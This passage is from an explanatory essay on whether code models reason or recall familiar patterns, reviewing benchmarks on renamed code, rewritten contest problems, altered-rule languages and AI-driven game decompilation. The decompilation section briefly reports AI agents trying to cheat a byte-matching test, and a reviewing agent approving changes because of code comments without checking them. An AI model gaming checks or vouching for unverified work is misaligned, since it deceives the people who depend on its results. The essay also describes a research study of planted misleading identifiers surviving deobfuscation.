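The type of problem matters here as much as the score. Przemysław Dębiak, a leading contest programmer known as Psyho, described the problems in this division as extremely heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement, which is close to Zheng and colleagues' definition of observation-heavy. The system solved three problems quickly. It had not solved the other two after two hours and several attempts, but it solved one after about three hours and the last later. If it had only needed to recognize a template, it would probably have finished much sooner.

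Five problems are a small sample, and the system used a large but unspecified amount of computing power. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that the best systems can only recombine standard solutions, because these problems included at least two that none of the world's best contestants could solve in the time available.

Practice on similar problems still improves scores a lot. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes training models on 22,000 selected contest problems. On the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, this training raised the smaller model's score from 130 points to 291. With a method that repeatedly writes, tests and improves solutions, the model reached 468, above the gold-medal threshold. A system built on the larger model took the 2026 contest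 under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the human contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best human scored 498.27.

The 2026 problems were new, so leaked answers can't explain that score. Familiarity with contest problems in general can explain part of it, as it does for human medalists, who practice for years. The score is still a fair measure of contest skill, but this familiarity makes it weaker evidence of kinds of reasoning that neither the model nor the contestant has practiced.

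Contest organizers have also started to respond to AI, which makes scores harder to compare over time. Zheng and colleagues found that o4-mini-high's rating fell from above 2300 to around 1900 over successive contests. They suggest that, to discourage cheating, organizers may have chosen problems that are hard for models. Scores can therefore fall on newer problems because organizers chose them to be hard for models, as well as because their answers have not leaked.

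### Rewriting a known problem

A more direct test is to change a well-known problem so that its old solution fails, though the choice of change matters. Suppose each digit of T in Substring 2 has its own weight, and the task is to minimize the total weight of the changed digits instead of their number. The old program would give wrong answers, but someone who understands it only has to multiply each term of the sum by a weight. If a model solved the original and failed this version, that would be good evidence that it had relied on the familiar solution.

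Now suppose instead that one operation can flip any unbroken run of digits in T. Write 1 where T differs from the chosen part of S and 0 where it matches. For the pattern 1101, the old program counts three changes, but two operations are enough, one for each run of 1s. The number of runs is

(switches between neighboring digits + first digit + last digit) / 2

which here is (2 + 1 + 1)/2 = 2. To count the switches for every position at once, the programmer can mark where neighboring digits change in S and in T, then compare those two new strings with the old FFT method. The template still works, but only after an extra observation that many people would miss. If models did worse on this version, part of the fall would come from the added difficulty.

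Published rewriting tests often mix the two kinds of change. EvoEval (2024) used a language model to turn HumanEval exercises into new ones, some with small changes to the requirements and others made harder. BenchEvolver's problems are mostly harder versions of existing ones. A lower score on such a set doesn't measure how much familiarity raised the original score.

To make these tests much more informative, researchers could ask programmers who don't know the originals to solve both versions, as Zhang and colleagues did with school arithmetic. They could also run the old solution on the new problem and compare its mistakes with the model's. If the mistakes match, the model probably followed the familiar version and missed the change. If they differ, the new version may just be too hard for the model.

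### WeirdML and the limits on attempts

Contest problems have exact answers, while much real programming involves improving something that already works. In the WeirdML benchmark, models write machine-learning programs for unusual tasks and are scored on the programs' accuracy. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares progress on WeirdML V2, the benchmark's second version, with progress on three other measures: a general capability index, an index of mathematics benchmarks and METR's estimate of the length of tasks that models can complete.

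Epoch AI fitted several curves to earlier results and checked how well each one predicted later results. For the three measures other than WeirdML V2, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. For WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best, so models kept improving, but there was no sign that progress had sped up.

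One possible explanation is that recent training has mostly helped with familiar kinds of task, and that unusual tasks reveal slower underlying progress. Epoch AI instead suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under limits like those in WeirdML V2, which allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Both explanations involve a mismatch with training, but only the first is about unfamiliar patterns. Giving models the same tasks with more attempts and ordinary tools would help distinguish the two.

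Missing data may also partly explain the result. Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, so it might not detect a change in pace even if one occurred.

### Where ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun came from

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of predictive performance as fast as possible on eight specialized chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. METR (2026) used an AI coding tool to help classify each record by the origin of its main idea. An imported idea applies an existing technique or library directly, an adapted one changes existing work significantly, and an invented one originated in the speedrun.

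| Source of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Imported | 6.7 times |
| Adapted | 3.0 times |
| Invented | 1.6 times |

Because the speedups multiply, their contributions are measured on a logarithmic scale, where imported ideas account for a little over half of the total. Humans did most of this work. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invented idea, compared with 33% of the later ones, because the early contributors were mainly catching up with published research. Using known methods well is therefore a large part of expert programming, and a model that does so isn't necessarily doing inferior work.

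Four of the records, all from late 2025 and early 2026, are credited to an AI agent and a human. METR classed the ideas behind them as imported or adapted, and none as deep. For example, one agent combined several steps of a calculation into a single faster routine, and another improved how a routine used memory.

This is weak evidence that agents lack original ideas. If a third of recent records are invented, four picked at random would include no invented ones about 20% of the time. METR itself finds the agents' records similar to recent human ones. It lacks information on how much the human partners directed the agents, how many attempts failed and how much computing power the agents used.

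An idea that seems original wouldn't settle the matter either, since a model might have read something similar in a research paper. Starting an agent from the latest record prevents the most direct kind of copying, but not borrowing from papers. One of the four agents, Station, did find a bug specific to the speedrun's own code. The compiled program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, and human contributors had missed this for months.

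## Code with its names removed or changed

A program's instructions determine what it does, and its names suggest what it is for. The computer needs only the instructions, so if a programmer changes a name everywhere it appears, the program behaves as before. People use both to understand code, and models may too. If a name like `balance` helps a model match the code to the right familiar pattern, the model's score should fall when the name is removed, even though the correct answer stays the same.

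Rewriting code so that it behaves the same but is harder to read is known as obfuscation. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested models on four kinds of obfuscation that change only names. Take a short function for bank withdrawals:

```python
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    if balance >= amount:
        balance = balance - amount
    return balance
```

The table shows how its first two lines might look under each kind.

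| Renaming | First line | Second line |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral placeholders | `def method1(var1, var2):` | `if var1 >= var2:` |
| Look-alike strings | `def lIIlI(lIlIl, lIllI):` | `if lIlIl >= lIllI:` |
| Terms from another field | `def glucagon(adrenaline, insulin):` | `if adrenaline >= insulin:` |
| Misleading names | `def add_interest(balance, rate):` | `if balance >= rate:` |

Given 100 and 30, every version returns 70. A reader who trusted the misleading names might expect 130.

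With neutral placeholders, nothing shows that the function concerns money. It could be booking train seats and turning away groups that are too large. Renaming removed real evidence of the function's purpose, so a model that can't identify it as a withdrawal hasn't misunderstood the code. The instructions still fully determine the output, so a drop in accuracy at predicting outputs is better evidence that the model was relying on names.

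### Summaries and outputs

Le, Pham and colleagues tested both tasks. For summaries, they used solutions to LiveCodeBench contest problems and ClassEval, a set of Python classes (bundles of related functions) with descriptive names. GPT-4o graded each summary against a reference, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Classes, original | Classes, renamed | Contest code, original | Contest code, renamed |
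|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

One of the classes implements Minesweeper. GPT-4o recognized the game from the original code, which has names like `sweep` and `check_won`. After the renaming, it described the grid updates line by line and never mentioned a game. Renaming does much less harm with contest code because the original names carry little information. Their median length is about two characters, compared with eight in ClassEval, and the algorithm itself usually reveals the purpose.

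To test output prediction, the researchers kept only the more complex programs (37 classes and 96 contest solutions) and ran each model five times on each program. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on contest code.

| Model | Original | Neutral | Look-alike | Another field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
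| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Every name change lowered every model's accuracy on contest code, and most of the changes did the same on the classes. Le, Pham and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks partly reward memorized associations between names and behavior.

The pattern of losses doesn't fit that conclusion very well, though. If models relied on what names mean, misleading names should lower scores the most, but on contest code they lowered them the least, by about 3 points on average. Look-alike strings such as `lIlIl` and `lIllI` lowered scores by 14 points. These strings remove meaning, but they also make variables easy to confuse, even for a careful human. Neutral placeholders avoid most of that problem, and they lowered scores by between 0.7 and 14.9 points. That range is probably the best estimate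 here of what the original names contributed.

The researchers also tested directly for memorized answers by giving the programs new inputs that should produce new outputs, then counting how often a model still gave the old output. On contest code, GPT-4o gave the old output 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike strings and twice with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick's counts were 9, 5 and 3, and DeepSeek V3 never did it. So names can apparently trigger a remembered answer. But GPT-4o's accuracy in the main test was almost the same with misleading names as with the original ones. If remembered answers had made up much of its score, misleading names should have lowered it more.

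### Writing code for a renamed project

Unfamiliar names can also make code harder to write. In *Unseen Horizons*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, OBFUSEVAL, from 1,354 functions in five open-source C projects. The model receives a description of a function, its first line and details of the surrounding code, and has to write the rest of the function. It gets five attempts, and the project's own tests grade them.

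OBFUSEVAL changes names fairly mildly. In its example from Redis, a widely used database, `addReplyNull(client *c)` becomes `appendResponseNull(ClientInfo *c)`. The new name still describes what the function does, so a model loses the project's familiar vocabulary but keeps most of the clues to the function's purpose. OBFUSEVAL also rewords the descriptions. Four models from 2023 and 2024 solved an average of 21.1% of the original tasks and 15.8% of the renamed ones.

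That average gives each project equal weight, although Redis supplies half of the functions. Weighting by the number of functions gives 19.3% before renaming and 16.9% after, a drop of 2.4 points instead of 5.3. On Redis alone, the rate fell only from 14.3% to 13.9%. Redis is probably the best known of the five projects, so if familiar names were inflating scores, its rate should have dropped more than most.

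Most of the loss seems to come from code that didn't compile into a runnable program. After the renaming, the share of tasks with at least one compiling answer fell from 36.9% to 27.5%, but the share of those tasks that also passed the tests stayed at about 57%. We would expect this if models sometimes called a function by its old name but understood the tasks about as well as before.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues also report a much larger relative drop of up to 62.5%, from 18.4% to 6.9% on a subset of 450 functions. Besides renaming, they merged the helper functions that each target function called into the target itself. Merging may leave the model with more code to write, so the drop can't be attributed to familiarity alone.

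### Translating and tracing protected code

Software companies often obfuscate code before they distribute it, to make it harder to copy. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (Wen, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well models translate such code into Python. It used five methods to obfuscate HumanEval solutions written in four other languages. Two of the methods replaced names with meaningless ones. The others added code that never runs, stripped out comments and spacing, or made changes designed to confuse language models. The table gives the percentage of translations that passed the tests.

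| Model | Original code | Obfuscated code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 88.3 | 90.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 76.5 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 71.8 | 59.6 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.1 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 53.9 | 67.2 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 16.8 | 15.2 |

The two strongest models' scores hardly changed, while most of the weaker models' scores fell more. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B is an odd exception, which suggests that something besides understanding influenced the scores. It writes long reasoning, so the limit of 2,500 tokens per answer may have cut some of its answers short.

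However, translation is a lenient test of understanding, because a model can translate a program line by line without knowing what it is for. The high scores show that the models could still produce working code after obfuscation, but memory may have helped, since the models had very likely seen these HumanEval problems before.

Predicting a program's output is harder when its names are removed or changed. In *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026) gave four small models Java programs and asked whether statements about the programs' results were true or false. Obfuscation lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 points. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, for example, fell from 76.5% to 64.0% on programs from HumanEval.

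A model can get half of such questions right by guessing, so that drop understates the loss. If a model works out a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, k falls from 53% to 28%. But these results combine renaming with added dead code, rearranged control flow and indirect function calls, so they don't show how much of the loss came from renaming.

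In one of their examples, a program calculates the number of ways to choose two items from three. With the function named `binomialCoefficient`, the model recognized the standard formula and answered 3. With the name removed and extra code added, the model followed the program step by step and also answered 3. Using the name was a sensible shortcut that required knowing the mathematics. It would fail only if the function didn't do what its name implied, so tests that change a program's behavior are a useful complement.

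Rong and colleagues also recovered much of the lost accuracy without further training. They used an automatic analysis to find the parts of the program that affected the result, then increased the weight the model gave to those parts. The small models could therefore do more of the tracing than their first scores suggested, once the analysis had picked out the relevant code.

### Wrong names that survive a cleanup

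Researchers can also ask models to make obfuscated code readable. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, put wrong names in a JavaScript program that arranges the points of a diagram by simulating forces between them. He changed `repulsion` to `attraction` and `damping` to `amplification`, obfuscated the program, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to clean it up.

The model kept the wrong names in its cleaned-up code in all eight standard runs, all five runs with a second program, which finds routes, and all 12 runs of a follow-up test. Most of the follow-up runs included an instruction to check the names, and one version of the instructions included a warning that someone might have planted false ones. Yet in 15 of the 17 responses that Guzmán Lorenzo examined, the model described the operation correctly in its comments. For example, it might name a variable `attraction`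 but comment that it sets the strength of repulsion.

This is hard to explain as a failure to understand the code, because the model corrected the wrong names when the program was readable to begin with. When Guzmán Lorenzo asked for a fresh implementation instead of a cleanup, the wrong names appeared in only one of five runs for the diagram program and none of five for the other. The model may have taken a cleanup to mean restoring the original text, in which case keeping the names was arguably right. The evidence covers two programs and mainly one model, and Guzmán Lorenzo judged the comments himself, knowing which names were wrong.

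This implies that, in benchmarks, the names a model writes are a poor measure of what it has worked out. Recovering the original names is also very hard. In *More Context, Mixed Results*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models on obfuscated code from 51 Java projects, and the best setup recovered 16.4% of the names exactly. Many misses were reasonable, such as `getResource` for `getURL`.

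### Rebuilding games from finished programs

Compiling a program to machine code usually discards most of its names and all of its comments. Hobbyists who want to modify old games or run them on new machines therefore try to reconstruct the source code, a process called decompilation. In October 2026 AI agents became good enough at this to disrupt the hobby. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that the community site decomp.dev closed because AI had overrun it. The site's administrator wrote that even a moderately sized game used to take a group of volunteers years.

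Many of these projects aim for a matching decompilation, which TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* describes as source code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original game. An agent can write a function, compile it, compare the bytes and try again for hours without human help. In the withdrawal function, replacing `>=` with `>` would normally change the bytes, so the comparison would catch the change even if no test covered a customer emptying an account.

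Heumann's *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (2026) gives the most detailed account. He and several collaborators used Claude and OpenAI models to rebuild a first-person shooter, which Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* identifies as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 (2009). After a month, the agents had decompiled about 80% of the game, and it started, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had misread data types, invented some logic and left other logic out.

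Another agent, which was supposed to review this work, often accepted changes because comments in the code justified them, without checking those claims against the original game. Even agents using strong models could rely on plausible language instead of checking what the program did. Heumann concluded that the agents needed an automatic test of whether each function matched the original. The agents first tried to cheat the test, according to Tom's Hardware, but 99% of the game's functions are now present and 83% match byte for byte.

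This is strong evidence that current models can reconstruct what a large program does without helpful names. The models had no existing text to copy for most of these functions, and a merely plausible guess would be very unlikely to match byte for byte. The small drops on short exercises look minor in comparison.

However, the agents had far more help than a model gets in a single-answer test. The project used an estimated 600 to 700 billion tokens, and a check flagged every function the agents got wrong. The first month suggests that without such a check, even capable models may fill gaps with code that only looks right. Some games also retain original names in their symbols and debugging information, which recent models are better at cross-referencing, according to the decomp.dev administrator. TechSpot reports that many of the projects in the news were finishing five or six years of work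 by volunteers.

Matching the bytes doesn't guarantee natural code either. The blog post *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* notes that a function can match because it exploits a quirk of the compiler, even though the original programmer would have written something simpler.

Tests on private programs give a better idea of how much a model's performance depends on familiarity with the code. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a set of challenges built from compiled private programs. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Because the programs are private, the models are unlikely to have relied on memorized source code, though the programs may still use standard algorithms.

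Removing names makes code less familiar, but standard algorithms can still be recognizable from their structure. *Decompiling the Synergy* compared people reverse engineering software with and without a language model. The model's help made people up to 2.4 times faster at sorting through functions that implemented known algorithms.

### Comparison with people

People rely on names too, so the useful figure is how much more a model loses than people do:

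extra loss = (model's original score − model's renamed score) − (people's original score − people's renamed score)

For *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) had 50 computer science students predict the output of functions without running them, and collected 600 predictions in all. For *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) then gave the same 20 functions to several small models. The table compares the students with the two best models.

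| Reader | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |

Meaningless names made almost no difference to either model. With misleading names, the DeepSeek model's score fell by 12.0 points and the students' score by 2.4, a difference of 9.6 points. This suggests that misleading names affected the model more than they affected people, but the students gave only about 120 answers per version, so their 2.4-point drop has a standard error of about 6 points. The true difference could be much smaller or larger.

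The students also spent longer on the obfuscated programs, including those with rearranged control flow. They averaged 140 seconds on each original program and about a minute more on each obfuscated one. Some of the effect of losing the names therefore appeared as extra time instead of wrong answers. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to let models reason for longer too and record the extra time.

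This baseline probably understates how much people gain from good names. Even in the "original" programs, Nguyen and colleagues had replaced the function's name with a placeholder, because a name like `bubblesort` would reveal the answer. Only the misleading version had a descriptive function name, and it was false. Students may also perform differently from professionals. The most experienced group did better with misleading names than with the original ones, 55.6% against 40.5%, but these figures come from very few answers. A more useful study would give experienced programmers the programs from *When Names Disappear* with and without their real function names, and check whether removing the names hurts their performance as much as it hurt the models'.

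## Programming languages with altered rules

Researchers can keep a familiar language's appearance but change one of its rules, so that the same code does something else. This is the reverse of renaming, which changes how code looks but not what it does. A model that continues familiar patterns will give the answer that was right under the old rule, while one that works from the stated rule will adjust. Researchers call these tests counterfactual because the model has to work out what would follow if the rule were different.

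### A Python whose lists start at 1

Python numbers the items in a list from 0, so `prices[1]` is the second price. For their test, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, invented ThonPy, which looks exactly like Python but numbers the items from 1. The function `range`, which supplies the numbers for a loop, also starts at 1 but still stops just short of its upper limit. Take a common kind of Python loop:

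```python
prices = [30, 10, 20]
total = 0
for i in range(len(prices)):
    total = total + prices[i]
print(total)
```

In Python, `range(3)` gives 0, 1 and 2, so the loop adds all three prices and prints 60. In ThonPy it gives only 1 and 2, the positions of 30 and 10, so the program prints 40. A reader who forgets the new rule will answer 60, and so will one who remembers that the list starts at 1 but assumes the loop still covers every item. To add all three prices in ThonPy, the programmer has to write `range(len(prices) + 1)`, which would crash this program in Python.

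Wu and colleagues used HumanEval exercises to test whether models could predict a program's output, reasoning step by step, and whether they could write programs. The table covers the 113 outputs and 53 programs for which the rule change matters. The last column shows the results of a separate check that the models had understood the rule, using simple questions such as what `"qrstu"[4]` means in ThonPy (`t`, not `u`).

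| Model | Outputs, Python | Outputs, ThonPy | Programs, Python | Programs, ThonPy | Simple checks, ThonPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 82.5% | 40.5% | 90.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.0% | 10.6% | 68.9% | 25.1% | 25.9% |
| Claude 1.3 | 36.3% | 6.2% | 47.6% | 15.7% | 37.3% |

GPT-3.5 and Claude failed most of the simple checks, so they may have scored low only because they ignored or misread the rule. GPT-4 passed most of the checks, but its accuracy still fell by about two thirds at predicting outputs and by half at writing programs.

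Occasional errors in applying the new rule could produce much of that fall, though. Suppose GPT-4 applies the rule correctly 90.9% of the time, as it did in the checks, and a program uses the rule 11 times, as a loop over a short list easily can. If the errors are independent, the probability that GPT-4 applies the rule correctly all 11 times is 0.909¹¹, or 35%. Multiplying this by its 73.5% accuracy in Python gives 26%, close to the 24.8% it scored.

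Habit can't explain all of the loss either. Wu and colleagues also report scores on the full set of 164 problems, where GPT-4 fell from 87.4% in Python to 68.2% in ThonPy. Removing the 53 problems in the table leaves 111 whose ordinary Python solutions also pass in ThonPy. On those, GPT-4's score works out at about 90% in Python and 81% in ThonPy. Since the usual solutions would have been correct, GPT-4 probably lost those nine points by adapting its code incorrectly.

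ThonPy is also more awkward than most real languages that count from 1. In MATLAB and R, a loop from 1 to n normally includes n. Some of the fall in GPT-4's score therefore reflects added difficulty.

Their arithmetic test separates the two somewhat better. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2% of the time in base 10, 60.2% in base 8 and 38.6% in base 9. Base 9 is hardly more difficult than base 8, but it is much rarer in text about computing. Wu and colleagues also found that models that did better under the usual rules generally did better under the changed ones, so they argue that ordinary benchmarks remain useful.

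### Swapped functions and larger models

Python itself lets programmers change what some names mean. The function `len` gives the length of a list or text, and `print` displays something. After the line

`len, print = print, len`

each does the other's job. To display the length of `x`, the programmer must now write `len(print(x))`.

*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 1,000 real functions from GitHub, each preceded by a swap like this one. It compared the probability a model gave to the original code, which the swap had made wrong, with the probability the model gave to a corrected version. Every model gave the wrong version a higher probability for every function.

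Accuracy was already zero, so a larger model could do worse only by preferring the wrong code more strongly. Larger models in the OPT and GPT-3 families generally had a stronger preference for it. Size made little difference among the CodeGen models, which had more training on code. The larger of two Codex models did better, but two models are too few to show a trend.

A weakness of this method is that it measures which text is likely to come next, not which program the model would judge correct. Almost nobody swaps `len` and `print` in real code, so a good predictor might reasonably assign a higher probability to code that uses them normally, even after a swap. Miceli-Barone and colleagues therefore showed chat models both versions and asked them to pick the correct one. Two Claude models were right 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4%, while guessing would have scored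 about 50%. The models therefore systematically chose the familiar version, which is better evidence that they rely on familiar patterns than a score near 50% would be.

A larger model can do worse even if it understands the swap better. Suppose a small model has learned the usual pattern roughly and favors the familiar code by 9 to 1, while a larger model has learned it well and favors it by 999 to 1. The swap line reduces the small model's odds by a factor of 4 and the larger model's by a factor of 32:

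- Small model: 9/4 = 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance of the wrong version
- Larger model: 999/32 ≈ 31 to 1, or a 97% chance of the wrong version

The larger model gives the swap eight times as much weight as the smaller one does, but its bias toward the usual pattern has grown even more. Pretraining encourages this because swaps are so rare that learning the usual pattern lowers the loss far more than learning to account for them. Still larger models would start to improve if their response to the swap grew faster than this bias.

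### Models as interpreters

An interpreter is a program that runs code by applying the language's rules one step at a time. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, asked models to do this job themselves. Their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, uses a small language resembling C. The model receives the language's grammar, a complete set of formal rules and a program. It then has to do one of three things:

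- give the final value of every variable;
- list the rules that apply while a short piece of code runs;
- write out the whole run, with every rule and every intermediate value.

Thimmaiah and colleagues altered the language in two ways. The first swaps the meanings of familiar symbols, so `+` subtracts, `-` adds and `>=` means "at most". The earlier withdrawal code would then leave a balance of 100 unchanged when a customer asked for 30, but raise a balance of 30 to 130 when a customer asked for 100. The second replaces the symbols and keywords with letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script, which almost never appears in training data.

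Both versions require the model to look up what each symbol means, but only the swapped version's rules conflict with an existing habit. Comparing the two therefore measures habit interference better than comparing either one with the normal language. The table shows the percentage of programs for which models found the correct final values. The programs were written by people and were short, with a median of 19 lines. The last four models in the table, like o1 and o3, are reasoning models.

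| Model | Usual rules | New symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, answering directly | 29 | 12 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, told to reason step by step | 77 | 56 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, told to reason step by step | 78 | 38 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 93 | 72 | 21 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 84 | 41 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 94 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 94 | 97 |

With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5 handled more than half of the programs written with symbols from a script it had probably hardly ever seen, but only 8% of those in which `+` meant minus. So it could often follow unfamiliar rules when it didn't have to override a familiar meaning. The new symbols split into more tokens than the usual ones. If that made them harder for the model to read, the comparison understates how much the usual meaning of `+` interfered.

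Misunderstanding the formal notation is an unlikely cause, since most of the models matched the rules to plain descriptions almost perfectly in a separate multiple-choice test. But the choice of notation did affect scores. The table uses the coarser of two notations. With swapped meanings, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 71% in this notation and 7% in a finer one that breaks each calculation into smaller steps, while o3-mini scored 41% and 63%. A model unable to apply altered rules could not have scored 71% in either notation.

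Gemini 2.5 Pro is a clear exception to the claim in the paper's title, at least on short programs. On longer ones, with a median of 106 lines, swapping the meanings lowered its score from 94% to 85%. On random, machine-generated programs of about 800 lines, swapping lowered its score from 69% to 26%, while the new symbols lowered it to 49%. The model apparently reverted to the usual meanings when it had to keep track of much more, though small errors would also add up over a program that long.

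Most models could not write out a program's whole run correctly under any rules. Only four got any right, and Gemini did best. In the finer notation, it got 32% right under the usual rules and 35% under each of the two alterations, so its difficulty there was with long, exact records rather than the altered rules.

### Results from 2026

Nobody appears to have published results on ThonPy, swapped Python functions or PLSemanticsBench for the leading models of late 2026. The closest follow-up is *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind PLSemanticsBench. Models had to give a much shorter answer, stating whether a program would run successfully and, if not, which rule it broke. When the symbols for multiplication and division are swapped, for instance, `10 / 0` is a valid multiplication and `10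 * 0` is a division by zero.

The study also used new symbols that each take up a single token. The models still did especially badly under both alterations, so having to write long answers can't fully explain the earlier failures. But the study covered only open-source models and doesn't show whether the best current models have the same weakness.

In a related test, *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) evaluated a more recent leading model, GPT-5.2. It correctly predicted the output of 99% of the programs in a standard benchmark, but its accuracy declined by 20% to 24% when they changed the programs' inputs. Because the language's rules stayed the same, this is evidence that the model's predictions are fragile, not that it has trouble overriding a rule.

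### Habit interference and the ability to reason

People also struggle to override habits. In the Stroop task, an experiment from 1935, people name the color of the ink a word is printed in. They are slower when the word "red" appears in blue ink, although they know what blue is. A Python programmer who switches to MATLAB will likewise make mistakes with list positions for a while, because Python numbers them from 0 and MATLAB from 1. These mistakes don't mean that the programmer can't reason.

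*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) adapts the Stroop idea to language models by giving familiar words temporary new meanings. It compares these words with others that have no competing meaning, while keeping the required answers the same. Interference appeared in all 11 open-weight model settings tested. In three of the four kinds of conflict, it was stronger where the model was more strongly biased toward the familiar meaning. According to the paper, ordinary accuracy can miss this interference, because the familiar meaning can still influence a model that answers correctly.

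A drop in scores under altered rules therefore shows that habit, added difficulty or both affected the answers, but not that the model can't reason about the new rule. As with rewritten contest problems, examining the wrong answers would help to distinguish between habit and difficulty. In the `prices` example, repeated answers of 60 would suggest that the model followed the Python rule out of habit or only partly adjusted to the new one.

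An even more informative experiment would give the same model more and more room to think, under both the usual and the altered rules. Wu and colleagues expect, though they didn't test it, that people would do worse under changed rules when short of time, but not necessarily when they had ample time to reason and revise. If the model's performance gap closed with more thinking, it could apply the new rule but needed time to overcome its habit. A gap that remained would be evidence of a deeper limit.

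Evidence on whether more thinking time helps is mixed. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy at predicting the outputs of ThonPy programs only from 18.6% to 24.8%, and it barely helped Qwen2.5 with swapped symbols. Reasoning models did far better, and Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly closed the gap on short programs. However, these models were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking time.

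Examples and repeated attempts helped more. After 16 worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy at adding in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, which suggests that it can learn the procedure. When it had ten attempts at each ThonPy program instead of one, the gap between Python and ThonPy shrank from 42 points to 28. But in the few cases where Miceli-Barone and colleagues hinted at the right answer over several rounds of conversation, GPT-4 still failed to use the swapped functions correctly.

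Researchers could also let models run their code and learn from the results. An agent that ran its ThonPy loop and saw 40 instead of 60 might add 1 to the upper limit by trial and error, without understanding the rule. To check for understanding, researchers could let it practice with feedback on some programs, then test it without feedback on others that use the rule differently, such as extracting part of a text. Giving the same practice in ordinary Python would show how much of the improvement came from practice in general.

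## Libraries the model has not seen

A task involving a new library uses a familiar programming language and may be otherwise ordinary, but it requires functions that weren't in the model's training data. A model that succeeds only when given the documentation was missing knowledge of the library, while one that fails even with complete documentation couldn't apply that information.

Models tend to avoid unfamiliar libraries when they can choose their own. Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, tested six models from 2024 on 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow. The outside libraries the models chose had a median age of nearly eight years. This is partly because the questions dated from 2018 to 2023, but a test that lets the model choose its libraries will rarely show how well it can use a new one.

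### Four ways to fail

Suppose a bank has its own Python library. The function `reserve(account, amount)` sets money aside for a withdrawal and returns a ticket, and `pay(ticket)` hands the money over. A model writing a withdrawal program could fail in four ways:

- It doesn't know that `reserve` exists, so it writes its own balance check.
- It calls `reserve(100, account)`, with the inputs in the wrong order.
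- It chooses `freeze(account)`, which blocks the whole account.
- It calls `reserve` correctly but never passes the ticket to `pay`, so the customer gets nothing.

A model that can't look up the name `reserve` can't work it out by reasoning. Documentation should supply the name and make wrong inputs and wrong choices less likely. But if a model is given the documentation for both functions and still leaves out the ticket, the error is one of programming rather than recall.

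### How NovelAPIBench finds unfamiliar functions

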